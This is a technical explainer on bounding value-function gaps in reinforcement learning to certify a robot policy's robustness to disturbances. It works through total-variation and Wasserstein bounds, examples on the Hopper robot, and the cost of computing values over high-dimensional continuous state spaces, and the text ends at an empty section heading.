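# Estimating value-function gaps in reinforcement learning to certify safety under disturbances

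## What is a value-function gap, and what would a bound on it certify?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a control policy by trial and error. An algorithm runs the policy, usually in a simulator, records a numerical reward at every step and adjusts the policy to increase the total. The resulting policy works well under its training conditions, but a high training score doesn't guarantee that it will still work when a real robot carries a heavier load, is pushed or has a faulty sensor. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares families of learned controllers by the guarantees that come with them, and lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which needs no model of the system's dynamics.

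One proposal is to measure how far the policy's expected reward can fall. A value-function gap is the difference between a favourable and an unfavourable value of this expectation, and a proven upper bound on the gap would count as evidence of robustness. The strength of this evidence depends on which two values we compare and how certain we are of them. It also depends on whether expected reward is closely related to safety, which is less obvious than it may seem.

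### States, rewards and values

In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a standard test problem, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward without falling over. Its *state*, s, consists of eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of three joints, and six velocities. An *action*, a, is a set of three torques, one per joint. The *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a) describe how likely each next state s′ is after the robot takes action a in state s. The *policy*, π, assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

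The *reward* for a step is 1 if the robot is still upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small charge for large torques. A run ends once the torso drops to a height of 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, and otherwise after 1,000 steps, which amount to eight seconds. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. The discounted total over one run is the *return*, and the *value function* is the average return from a given state when the policy acts:

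V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here E is the expectation over the randomness in the policy and the transitions. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stood forever would have a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, if we ignore the torque penalty and the time limit. A fallen robot has a value of 0 because its run is over.

### Kinds of disturbance

A disturbance of the dynamics, such as wind, a slippery floor or a torso of the wrong length, changes P, so the robot does what the policy intended but ends up somewhere unexpected. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of disturbed test problems, gives the example of a torso length that shifts from 0.3 to 0.5. A disturbance of the observation leaves the robot and its surroundings unchanged but corrupts the reading that the policy receives. The true state is s, but the policy acts on some other state ν(s), so the robot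 does the wrong thing for the state it is in. *Robust Gymnasium* also disturbs the action itself, as a weak motor would. For most purposes, one can treat this as a change in the dynamics, since a given command now leads to a different next state.

Disturbances of the dynamics also differ in ways that matter in practice. A push comes from outside and may pass, while an error in the robot's assumed mass lasts for the whole run. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that training against adversarial pushes also helped simulated robots whose mass differed from the assumed value, most clearly a double pendulum. This experimental result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that protection against one disturbance carries over to the other.

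The other distinction is in what is assumed about the disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues describe two common settings. In the first, the disturbance follows a known probability distribution. In the second, it is known only to stay inside a bounded set. A guarantee in the second setting has to cover the most harmful disturbance in the set, so the literature calls the disturbance *adversarial* even when there is no opponent. The set of disturbances that a guarantee must cover is the *uncertainty set*.

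Random noise is a poor substitute for the worst case. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car to run fast between two boundaries without crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. After training with random noise on its readings, the car committed no violations in undisturbed runs. When an attacker chose false readings from the same range to maximise violations, the violation cost rose from zero to about 184 per run. Gu and colleagues found that noise picked by a language model from a fixed range also hurt a four-legged robot's performance more than uniform noise from that range.

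### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

| Quantity | Formula | What differs between the two terms | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function range (VFR) | maxₛ V(s) − minₛ V(s) | the state | the policy and the undisturbed dynamics |
| Disturbance gap | V⁺(s) − V⁻(s) | the disturbance | the policy and the starting state |
| Value error | Ṽ(s) − V(s) | the function, learned or true | the policy, the state and the dynamics |

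*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces the value function range (VFR), which compares the value of the best state with that of the worst. Its definition involves no disturbance, but it is relevant to robustness because a theorem in the same paper uses the VFR and the size of a disturbance to bound how much that disturbance can reduce the return.

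The disturbance gap measures how much a policy's value from a fixed starting state s can vary with the disturbance. V⁺(s) is the policy's value under the most favourable member of the uncertainty set, and V⁻(s) is its value under the most harmful one. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) studies how to estimate both values for a fixed policy, meaning one that does not adapt once the disturbance appears.

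Value error is the difference between Ṽ, the value function that a learning algorithm fitted, and V, the true value function. It measures how wrong the fit is, not the effect of disturbances or the quality of the policy. The largest absolute difference over all states is the *uniform value error*.

A small example shows how these quantities differ. Suppose a robot either stands forever, with a reward of 1 per step, or lies on the floor forever, with a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the values are 100 and 0, so the VFR is 100. Suppose also that the allowed disturbances are light taps that can neither topple a standing robot nor raise a fallen one. The best and worst cases then coincide in each state, so the disturbance gap is zero in both. If the learned function returns 100 and 0, the value error is also zero. If it returns 100 for both states, the uniform value error is 100, and the VFR computed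 from it would be 0 instead of 100, even though the robot may be on the floor.

The disturbance gap also depends heavily on how the uncertainty set is defined. Bennett and colleagues allow every transition law whose probability for each next state lies between 1/Λ and Λ times the original, where the user picks Λ ≥ 1, so a next state with probability zero keeps probability zero. Hopper's physics are deterministic after the random start, so the set contains only the original dynamics and the disturbance gap is zero for every finite Λ, even though a hard shove would still make the simulated robot fall. A zero gap is informative only if the set contains the disturbances of concern.

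### Estimates and certificates

An estimate should be close to the true value but may be too high or too low. Here, a certificate is a one-sided bound proved for every case in a stated set or shown to hold with a stated probability. Control theorists often reserve the word for the function used in the proof. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, name Lyapunov functions, which guarantee stability, and barrier functions, which guarantee that the system respects its constraints.

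Overestimating the worst-case value V⁻(s) is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose an operator will deploy a robot only if its worst-case value is at least 50. If the true value is 40 and the estimate is 60, the operator deploys an inadequate robot. If the true value is 55 and the estimate is 20, the operator rejects a good robot, which is wasteful but harms nobody. A certificate for V⁻ therefore has to be a lower bound.

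With the gap the direction turns round, and one needs an upper bound. If the undisturbed dynamics belong to the uncertainty set, V(s) lies between V⁻(s) and V⁺(s), so an upper bound B on the disturbance gap gives

V⁻(s) ≥ V(s) − B

A bound B on the gap would certify that, from state s, no disturbance in the set lowers the policy's expected return by more than B. Calculating a lower bound on the expected return itself also requires V(s). A learned estimate of V(s) that is 10 too high raises the calculated lower bound by 10.

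When a stress test errs, it makes a policy look safer than it is. Any disturbance a tester tries gives a value at or above V⁻, because V⁻ is the value under the worst disturbance. Liu and colleagues attacked another version of their car, which they had trained without noise. An attacker that changed the policy's behaviour as much as possible in risky situations produced a violation cost of 3.7 per run, so a tester using only that attacker would have reported a fairly safe car. An attacker that aimed directly at violations, with the same limit on the size of the false readings, produced a cost of 184.

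Statistical estimates can fail in the same way, since bounds computed from a finite sample may be too tight by chance. Bennett and colleagues add a margin for sampling noise and build their estimator so that certain errors in the quantities it uses widen the interval between worst and best case and never narrow it.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. At the highest level, the system satisfies its constraints at every step, whatever disturbance occurs. At the middle level, it satisfies each constraint with probability at least p. At the lowest level, training only encourages the system to satisfy its constraints. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places most research on safe reinforcement learning at this lowest level, where methods need no explicit model of the robot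 or its environment.

A probability needs careful reading. Brunke and colleagues attach p to each time step. If a robot satisfies its constraint with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37 percent of the time. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach the probability to the whole run instead:

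P( sₜ lies in the safe set for every t from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over both the random start and the transitions. Hopper's starts lie within 0.005 of one standing pose in every coordinate, so a 99 percent guarantee over those starts gives no information about a robot that someone sets down crooked. A guarantee for all states would cover that case, but it would also have to cover many states that no run reaches, so it is harder to get.

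Sampling adds a separate source of randomness. Mestres and colleagues also bound how far a policy can violate its constraint during training, but that bound can fail if the sampled runs are unrepresentative. The failure probability they allow grows in proportion to the number of training updates.

### Expected return and constraint violations

Even a perfect certificate for V⁻ concerns an average of summed rewards, which doesn't determine how often the robot falls. Suppose an undisturbed Hopper collects a reward of 3 per step for 1,000 steps, or 3,000 in total without discounting. Under one disturbance, one run in a hundred ends in an immediate fall and the others are unaffected. Under another, every run ends in a fall at step 990. The expected total is 2,970 in both cases, a loss of 1 percent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the last ten steps carry less than a hundred-thousandth of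 the return, so the fall at step 990 barely changes the value.

Reward may not measure the constraint. Liu and colleagues also ran the speed-limit task with a simulated drone. Under their violation-seeking attack, the drone's reward fell from 346.1 to 339.6, or about 2 percent, while its violation cost rose from 0 to 79. A second attack, which chose false readings to raise the reward, brought it to 359.0 and produced almost the same violation cost, because a drone that breaks the speed limit covers more ground. In a task like this, the disturbance at the favourable end of the gap may itself make the robot unsafe, so a narrow gap in reward is weak evidence about violations.

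A common remedy is to score violations separately from reward and cap their expected total. This helps, but as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, meeting such a cap does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories. A cap of one unsafe step per run on average permits one such step in every run, or a hundred in one run out of a hundred and none in the others.

Mestres and colleagues point out that, with a suitable cost, meeting the budget also limits the probability of any violation, although the two conditions are not equivalent. If every unsafe step costs 1 and the expected undiscounted total is at most 0.01, then at most one run in a hundred can contain an unsafe step, because each such run costs at least 1. But a policy can meet this 1 percent limit and still exceed the budget. If it takes 500 unsafe steps in one run out of a thousand and none in the others, its expected total is 0.5, which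 is fifty times the budget.

The difficulty therefore comes from what the value function sums and averages. Suppose a run is finite and undiscounted, and the reward is −1 at the first violation, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. Then V(s) is minus the probability of a violation, and a proof that V⁻(s) ≥ −0.01 certifies that no allowed disturbance raises that probability above 1 percent. If the requirement is that the system never enter an unsafe set, the value function can use the worst violation along the trajectory instead of a sum. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys safety value functions of this kind.

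## How does the gap between a policy's best and worst states limit the harm of a disturbance?

A disturbance of the dynamics harms a policy by putting the robot in a worse state than it would otherwise have reached. If the policy's best and worst states have similar values, reaching a worse one does little harm. Ying and colleagues formalize this idea in two theorems, one for disturbed transitions and one for disturbed observations.

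### Disturbed transitions

Let P be the undisturbed transition probabilities and P̂ the disturbed ones, and let V and V̂ be the same policy's values under each. To keep the notation short, r(s) and P(s′ | s) stand for averages over the policy's actions in state s. A value function satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a state into the reward for the current step and the discounted value of the next state:

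V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

The sums run over all next states s′. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V(s′), gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = γ g(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

with g(s) = Σ [P̂(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s)] V(s′)

Here g(s) is the change in the expected value of the next state if the disturbance acts for one step and the dynamics then return to normal. The last term contains the same difference V̂ − V one step later, so we can substitute the equation into itself again and again:

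V̂(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ γ g(s₀) + γ² g(s₁) + γ³ g(s₂) + … ]

The disturbed robot visits the states s₁, s₂ and so on. The weights γ, γ², γ³, … add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. The total change in value is therefore exactly γ/(1 − γ) times a weighted average of g over these states.

The next step bounds g. The *total variation (TV) distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It equals half their L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences Σ |P̂(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s)|. Both distributions sum to 1, so their differences sum to 0, and we can subtract any constant from V without changing g. The best choice is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, because no state's value lies further than VFR/2 from it. So

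|g(s)| ≤ (VFR/2) × L1 distance = VFR × TV distance

Put differently, the disturbance moves some probability from one set of next states to another, and no unit of probability can lose more than the VFR on the way. If ε is the largest TV distance over all states and actions, then

|V̂(s₀) − V(s₀)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ε × VFR

Ying and colleagues' theorem has 2γ/(1 − γ) in place of γ/(1 − γ). The version without the 2 is derived here, though the last line of their proof also lacks it. A different convention for TV distance doesn't explain the extra factor, because if TV meant the full L1 distance, the constant would be even smaller, at γ/(2(1 − γ)). The published bound is correct but at least twice as large as it needs to be.

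The same inequality holds for every transition law within TV distance ε of the original, so V⁻(s) ≥ V(s) − γ/(1 − γ) × ε × VFR. This bound is a certificate if ε and the VFR are proven upper bounds and V(s) is exact or a proven lower bound. It also holds when the disturbance changes from step to step, as a passing push does, but it assumes that the disturbance does not change the expected reward for each state and action. In Hopper, the speed reward depends on how far the robot moves during the step, so a disturbance that slows the robot also changes this reward, and the bound needs an extra term.

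### Disturbed observations

When a sensor reports ν(s) instead of s, the policy draws its action from π(· | ν(s)) instead of π(· | s). Let ε_π be the largest TV distance between these two action distributions. Ying and colleagues' second theorem is

|lost return| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ε_π × VFR + 2/(1 − γ) × ε_π × max |R|

As before, the first term arises because a wrong action leads to a wrong next state. The second term accounts for the wrong reward that the action earns immediately.

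*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state example that shows how much the second term matters. In each state, one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and the rewarded action isn't the same in all three states. The optimal policy earns 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 every state has a value of 100 and the VFR is 0. But an adversary that may replace any reading with any other can make the policy choose the unrewarded action every time, which reduces all three values to 0. The first term of the bound is 0 and the second is 200. A policy that ignores its readings and picks at random has a value of only 50 in each state, but the adversary can't lower that value because ε_π is 0.

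Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a bound for this setting, with no VFR in it:

lost return ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × ε_π × max |R|

They used it to justify a training penalty on how much the action distribution changes when the reading does. Ying and colleagues say their own bound is tighter. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is (99 × VFR + 200) × ε_π and the other is 19,802 × ε_π, so theirs is smaller whenever the VFR is below 198. The VFR can be at most 200, so the claim holds for nearly every policy. But in their proof, they replace the VFR with its largest possible value and get 20,000 × ε_π, which is slightly more than the other bound.

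The two bounds differ, and a small calculation suggests that the error is in the constant printed by Zhang and colleagues, which is too low. Take γ = 0.5 and a machine that earns 1 per step while it works. One wrong action breaks it, and it earns −1 per step from that step on. The undisturbed policy never errs, so the working state is worth 2. Suppose a false reading makes the policy choose the wrong action with probability 0.1 at each step. The working state's value V̂ then satisfies V̂ = 0.9 (1 + 0.5 V̂) + 0.1 × (−2), which gives about 1.27, a loss of 0.73. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows a loss of at most 0.6, while Ying and colleagues' allows 0.8. A certificate, unlike a motivation for a training penalty, should therefore use Ying and colleagues' later bound.

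### An example with a known loss

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, construct an example in which the exact loss is easy to calculate. As with the robot that either stands or lies on the floor forever, the first state earns 1 per step, the second earns 0, and the undisturbed robot never leaves either. With γ = 0.99 the VFR is again 100. Now let a disturbance move the robot from the first state to the second with probability 0.01 at each step. The TV distance is 0.01, and the disturbed value of the first state is

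V̂ = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V̂ = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50.25

The true loss is about 49.75. The sharpened VFR bound is 99 × 0.01 × 100 = 99. The published constant gives a bound of 198, almost twice the most the robot could lose.

The bound exceeds the true loss because it replaces an average with a maximum. It uses a TV distance of 0.01 for the whole run. But the disturbance has no effect in the second state, where the robot has no reward left to lose, and the disturbed robot spends only about half of its discounted time in the first state. The exact expression for the change in value accounts for this and gives 99 × 0.5025 × 0.01 × 100 ≈ 49.75.

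Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, average the TV distance over visited states in this way. They study learned models of environments whose parameters vary and bound how far the best policy in the model falls short of the best policy in the real environment. Averages are less pessimistic, but they must be taken over the right states. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to seek out. Rigter and colleagues address this problem by averaging over the states visited by an exploration policy designed to find the largest errors.

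### The simulation lemma and its exact form

The VFR theorem is a close relative of the *simulation lemma*, which bounds the error in a policy's value when one computes it in an inaccurate model. The mathematics is the same whether the second set of transition probabilities belongs to a faulty model or to a disturbed robot. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a correct reward function, the original lemma is

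|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × ε

Lobel and Parr write the bound with the L1 distance, which is 2ε, and divide by 2. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version for larger rewards that uses the highest possible value, V_max. In terms of TV distance, that version is γ/(1 − γ) × ε × V_max, which is the sharpened VFR bound with V_max in place of the VFR. It also confirms that the factor of 2 is unnecessary. If the reward function is also wrong by up to ε_R, the lemma adds ε_R/(1 − γ), the extra term that would be needed for Hopper's speed reward.

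In the two-state example the VFR equals V_max, so the simulation lemma gives 99 as well. Lobel and Parr trace the looseness to the usual proof, which assumes that another 1 percent of the probability can go to the wrong state at every step. After 200 steps, this adds up to 200 percent. One remedy is to cap the total. For finite runs, a lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) limits the accumulated TV distance after H steps to 1 or H times the one-step error, whichever is smaller. The paper applies the lemma to agents that choose between candidate actions. Adding such a cap to the discounted example lowers the bound from 99 to about 62.8.

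Lobel and Parr do better by following the probability that is still in the right place. At each step the disturbed and undisturbed distributions keep at least a fraction 1 − ε of their previous overlap, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^t. After 100 steps with ε = 0.01 it is still about 37 percent. Only the rest can lose reward, and for a correct reward function the discounted sum is

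|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

In the example, this bound is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75, which is exactly the true loss. The example is the worst case the proof permits. Probability moves at the maximum rate from the first state, which has the highest reward, to a state with the lowest, and never returns. The disturbance has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801.

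The VFR is still useful because Lobel and Parr's bound is exact for the worst environment with a given TV distance, and a disturbance does less harm in many others. Suppose that the fallen robot gets up again after ten steps without reward. Without disturbances, the value of the state just after a fall is then 0.99¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 90.4, and the VFR is only about 9.6. With the same 1 percent chance of a fall at each upright step, the bounds compare as follows.

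| | Permanent fall | Recovery after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| True loss | 49.75 | 8.65 |
| VFR bound of Ying and colleagues, as published | 198 | 18.9 |
| VFR bound without the factor 2 | 99 | 9.5 |
| Original simulation lemma | 99 | 99 |
| Exact form of Lobel and Parr | 49.75 | 49.75 |

The VFR bound is the tightest of the four when the policy can recover and the loosest when it can't. Since all four bounds are valid, one can use the smallest.

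For small disturbances, the choice between the VFR bound and the exact form matters little. To certify a loss of no more than 10 percent when a fall is permanent, the sharpened VFR bound requires a TV distance of at most 0.00101, and Lobel and Parr's bound requires at most 0.00112. Under either bound, the disturbance must affect no more than about one step in a thousand.

### Deterministic simulators

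That requirement is a serious problem in robotics because the standard simulators are deterministic. Given a state and action, the undisturbed simulator puts probability 1 on one next state. If the disturbed simulator puts probability 1 on a different one, however close, the two distributions don't overlap, so the TV distance between them is 1, its largest possible value.

Ying and colleagues trained each policy in the MuJoCo physics engine at the simulated robot's default mass, then tested it at other masses. The default masses are 6.36 for HalfCheetah, 3.53 for Walker2d and Hopper, and 34.6 for Swimmer. Returns fell further as the mass moved away from the default in either direction. Ying and colleagues regard this as consistent with their theorem, in which the bound grows with the size of the disturbance.

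But the TV distance doesn't grow with the change in mass. A heavier leg accelerates less under the same torque, so a Hopper with mass 3.54 reaches slightly different joint velocities from one with mass 3.53. The theorem takes the maximum over all states and actions, so a single such difference makes ε equal to 1, just as doubling the mass would. For a Hopper that collects about 3 per step, the best states are worth about 300 and a fallen robot is worth 0, so the policy can lose at most about 300. The sharpened bound permits a loss of 99 × 300 = 29,700, and the published bound permits twice that. The observed decline in returns may well be due to the size of the disturbance, but it isn't evidence for this theorem.

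Lobel and Parr's bound is already exact for a given TV distance, so a better proof can't tighten it. When ε = 1, the bound allows the policy to lose every reward after the first step. Averaging over visited states doesn't help much either, because a changed mass alters the next state almost everywhere the robot goes.

Adding random noise to the simulator would make the two distributions of next states overlap. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the disturbance shifts the next state by a small distance δ, the TV distance is about 0.4 δ/σ. Reducing it to 0.001 would require σ to be about 400 times δ. A robot that hops well under the original physics may not hop at all with that much noise. Even if it did, the certificate would apply to the noisy simulator, not the original.

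The observation theorem is less fragile as long as the policy is random. Many algorithms train a Gaussian policy, which adds noise to a mean action, so a small error in the reading shifts the action distribution only a little. If the operator turns this noise off after training, the policy always takes the mean action, and any change in that action makes ε_π equal to 1 again.

### Distances that respect geometry

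For deterministic dynamics, the term g in the exact expression for the change in value is the value of the state the robot reached at each step minus the value of the state it should have reached. The VFR bound assumes that one of these could be the best state and the other the worst. But two states a millimetre apart often have almost the same value, and a useful bound has to take this into account.

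The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If each distribution is concentrated at a single point, it is the distance between those points. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares it with TV distance in an example where the true dynamics add or subtract a number c₁ at random and the model adds or subtracts c₂. When the resulting distributions don't overlap, the TV distance is 1 regardless of c₁ and c₂, while the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

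To get from distances between states to differences in return, one needs to know how fast small differences grow. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant K if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of K. Let Δ be the largest one-step Wasserstein distance between the disturbed and undisturbed dynamics, K_R the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and K that of the dynamics with the policy in control. After n steps, the two distributions of states are at most Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) apart. Summing the discounted differences in reward gives Asadi and colleagues' bound:

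|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ γ K_R Δ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γK)]

Only one of the two dynamics, disturbed or undisturbed, needs to have the constant K. This is convenient because we may know the undisturbed simulator well but the disturbance only roughly.

In a simple example, a single coordinate x between −1 and 1 shrinks to 0.9x at each step, with reward −|x| and γ = 0.99, and a constant push adds 0.001 per step. Starting from x = 0, the pushed system drifts towards x = 0.01 and loses a discounted total of about 0.908. Asadi and colleagues' bound gives the same value. They prove that it is exact for deterministic linear dynamics with a linear reward, and the reward here is effectively linear because x never changes sign. The TV distance is 1 and the VFR is about 9.17, so the sharpened VFR bound is about 908. This is a thousand times too large because the bound allows for a push that moves x by 1 instead of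 0.001.

However, the improvement depends on K. With the same push and discount factor, the Wasserstein bound is 9.9 for K = 1 and 990 for K = 1.01. Once K reaches 1/γ, or about 1.0101, the bound is infinite. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar theorem for deterministic transitions, with additional factors for how sharply the policy changes with the state. Its denominator contains 1 − γη, where η corresponds to K, so its bound also diverges as η approaches 1/γ.

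These theorems are hard to apply to legged robots. Small differences in posture can grow quickly during a fall, and a slight difference in when a foot touches the ground causes a sudden difference in velocity. The policy may correct such differences over a whole stride, but the bound requires them to grow by no more than about 1 percent in every time step. Hopper's tilt limit is also a problem because a robot just inside it may recover and collect hundreds of points, while one just outside it gets nothing. No finite Lipschitz constant for the value function covers that jump, so the smoothness assumption fails at the boundary between a safe posture and a failed run.

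Geometric distances are still the better starting point in continuous state spaces, where Dann and colleagues recommend them over TV distance and related measures because they are more robust to estimation noise. Dann and colleagues also describe a more general weakness: a distance between transition laws that ignores the reward can be large for reasons unrelated to the return. For example, if a television in the background shows random static, a simulator that omits the static predicts a robot's surroundings badly but gives every policy its correct value. Wasserstein distance has this weakness too.

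### Policies that fail everywhere

Even where the TV distance is small, the VFR limits only how much a disturbance can change the return. For example, a policy might make a standing robot fall in its first step and never get up. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for that step and 0 afterwards, the standing state has a value of 1, the fallen state has a value of 0, and the VFR is 1. A policy that keeps the robot standing forever has a VFR of 100. Treating a small VFR as a measure of robustness would therefore rate the policy that always falls a hundred times better than the one that stands.

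Something close to this occurs in Ying and colleagues' experiments. Two of the algorithms they tested, a basic policy-gradient method and an earlier risk-sensitive one, produced policies whose returns changed little when the mass changed. Ying and colleagues call these policies robust and attribute the robustness to low VFR, which they infer from the low values of all the policies' states. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the two policies scored 12.8 and 7.4, so they had almost no return to lose when the body became heavier. PPO, a widely used algorithm, scored 3,372.2.

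The VFR is therefore useful only together with the undisturbed value. In the example with recovery after ten steps, an undisturbed value of 100 and a bound of 9.5 certify a disturbed value of at least 90.5, and the true value is about 91.4. For the policy that always falls, the same 1 percent disturbance gives a bound of 0.99, which correctly certifies a disturbed value of at least 0.01 even though the robot falls.

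In tasks with permanent failure, a good policy can't have a small VFR. A fallen Hopper has value 0 under every policy, so the VFR is at least the value of the policy's best state, and training can reduce the VFR only by lowering that value. Ying and colleagues recognise that this would defeat the purpose of training and prefer to raise the worst value. They consider the single worst state too pessimistic a target and its value too hard to estimate, so their algorithm instead constrains the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the return, an average over its worst outcomes.

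## Can the gap be computed in high-dimensional continuous control?

A fixed policy's value at one state is easy to estimate by running the robot many times from that state and averaging the returns. If the discounted returns lie between 0 and 300, the standard error after 900 runs is at most 5, regardless of the state's dimension. The VFR is much harder to compute because it depends on the highest and lowest values over all states, and a continuous state space has infinitely many states.

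### Accurate values at every state

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, worked out what it costs to know the optimal value function everywhere to within an error ε. In their setting the state has n coordinates and the action has m, all between 0 and 1. The reward and the probability density of the next state are both Lipschitz. An algorithm learns about the system through queries: it picks a state, an action and a possible next state, and receives the reward and the density at that point. In the worst case, the number of queries that any deterministic algorithm needs grows in proportion to

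[ 1 / ((1 − γ)² ε) ]^(2n + m)

The state dimension counts twice because each query involves a current and a next state. Hopper has 11 state coordinates and 3 torques, so the exponent is 2 × 11 + 3 = 25, and halving the error multiplies the number of queries by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The formula omits a constant factor, so it describes only how the number of queries grows, not its absolute value. Simple grid methods already achieve this growth rate, and no deterministic algorithm can improve on it.

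In the proof, Chow and Tsitsiklis construct a system with two regions that the state never leaves, one with a cost of 1 per step and the other with no cost. They divide the space of possible queries into small cells. If the algorithm makes too few queries, many cells contain none, and in those cells one can add a small probability of moving from the first region to the second. Every query still gets the same answer, so the algorithm returns the same value function for both systems. But their true values differ by more than 2ε, so its error must exceed ε on at least one of them. The added transition works like the rare permanent fall in Lobel and Parr's example. If it has a small probability p per step, it changes the value by about p/(1 − γ)², which explains the square in the formula.

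The bound has 1 − γ in place of (1 − γ)² if the system *mixes*, meaning some set of next states is possible from every state under every action, so the effect of the starting state soon fades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) quotes the bound in this form. The (1 − γ)² form applies to a robot whose run ends when it falls, because Chow and Tsitsiklis prove that it also holds for processes that can terminate.

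When the policy is fixed, there is no action to choose, so m drops out of the exponent. The exponent for Hopper is then 22, so halving the error still multiplies the number of queries by about 4 million. Requiring the error to be small only on average over the state space, rather than at every state, doesn't change the rate.

These exponents don't carry over exactly to Hopper, because its deterministic simulator returns the next state directly and has no density to query. For a fixed, deterministic policy, one run from each point of a grid is enough. Suppose every coordinate is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the value changes by at most 300 per unit of distance, measured by the largest coordinate difference. A grid with ten cells per coordinate then gives the best and worst values to within 15 each, so the error in their difference is at most 30, or 10 percent of a VFR of 300. The grid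 has 10¹¹ cells, and a run of 1,000 steps from the center of each takes 10¹⁴ steps in total, or about three years at a million steps per second.

Computing the gap on a grid would be feasible with enough machines. But if the value can change twice as fast, the grid needs 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as many cells. The value also jumps at Hopper's tilt limit, so no grid is fine enough to give a proof.

Good policies may be easier to find than accurate values are to compute. The 1989 paper claimed that the same bounds apply to finding a near-optimal policy. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) withdrew their short argument for this claim in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, although they still think the claim is probably true. The bounds and this claim concern the worst case over a large class of systems. Algorithms such as PPO find policies that hop well without an accurate value for every state.

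### Randomised algorithms

Random sampling avoids the exponential growth in some problems. Rust (1996), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved this for a class of systems with continuous states and finitely many actions. A fixed policy fits this description, because it amounts to having one action. The algorithm draws N random states s₁, …, s_N and replaces the average over all next states with a sum over the sample. For a fixed policy this gives

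V(s) ≈ r(s) + (γ/N) Σ p(s_k | s) V(s_k)

where p is the density of the next state. The algorithm first solves these equations at the N sampled states. The same formula then gives the value at any other state, so no interpolation is necessary. For d state coordinates, the cost grows no faster than d⁴/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴). Halving the error therefore multiplies this bound by only 16.

But the sum is accurate only if enough of the sampled states are plausible next states. Suppose a robot's state has 11 coordinates and changes so little in one step that the next state always lies in a box one tenth as wide as the state space in each direction. A random state falls into this box with probability 10⁻¹¹, so a sample of a million states would almost certainly contain no plausible next state.

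*A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* (Bray, 2022) proves a general version of this objection. Rust's algorithm can solve a system in polynomial time only if all but a vanishing fraction of the state variables behave almost like independent, uniform random numbers. Even if the sample is drawn from a different distribution, the number of variables that depend meaningfully on the previous state or action can grow only as fast as the logarithm of d, according to Bray's appendix, *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (2021). In a robot, every joint angle and velocity depends on its previous value. Rawat and Rust say it is still debated whether such randomisation applies generally.

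Neural networks can represent some sufficiently smooth value functions with relatively few parameters. A good approximation then takes less memory to store, but finding one through training is a non-convex optimisation problem. Random search does not remove that problem's exponential worst case.

### The search for the best and worst states

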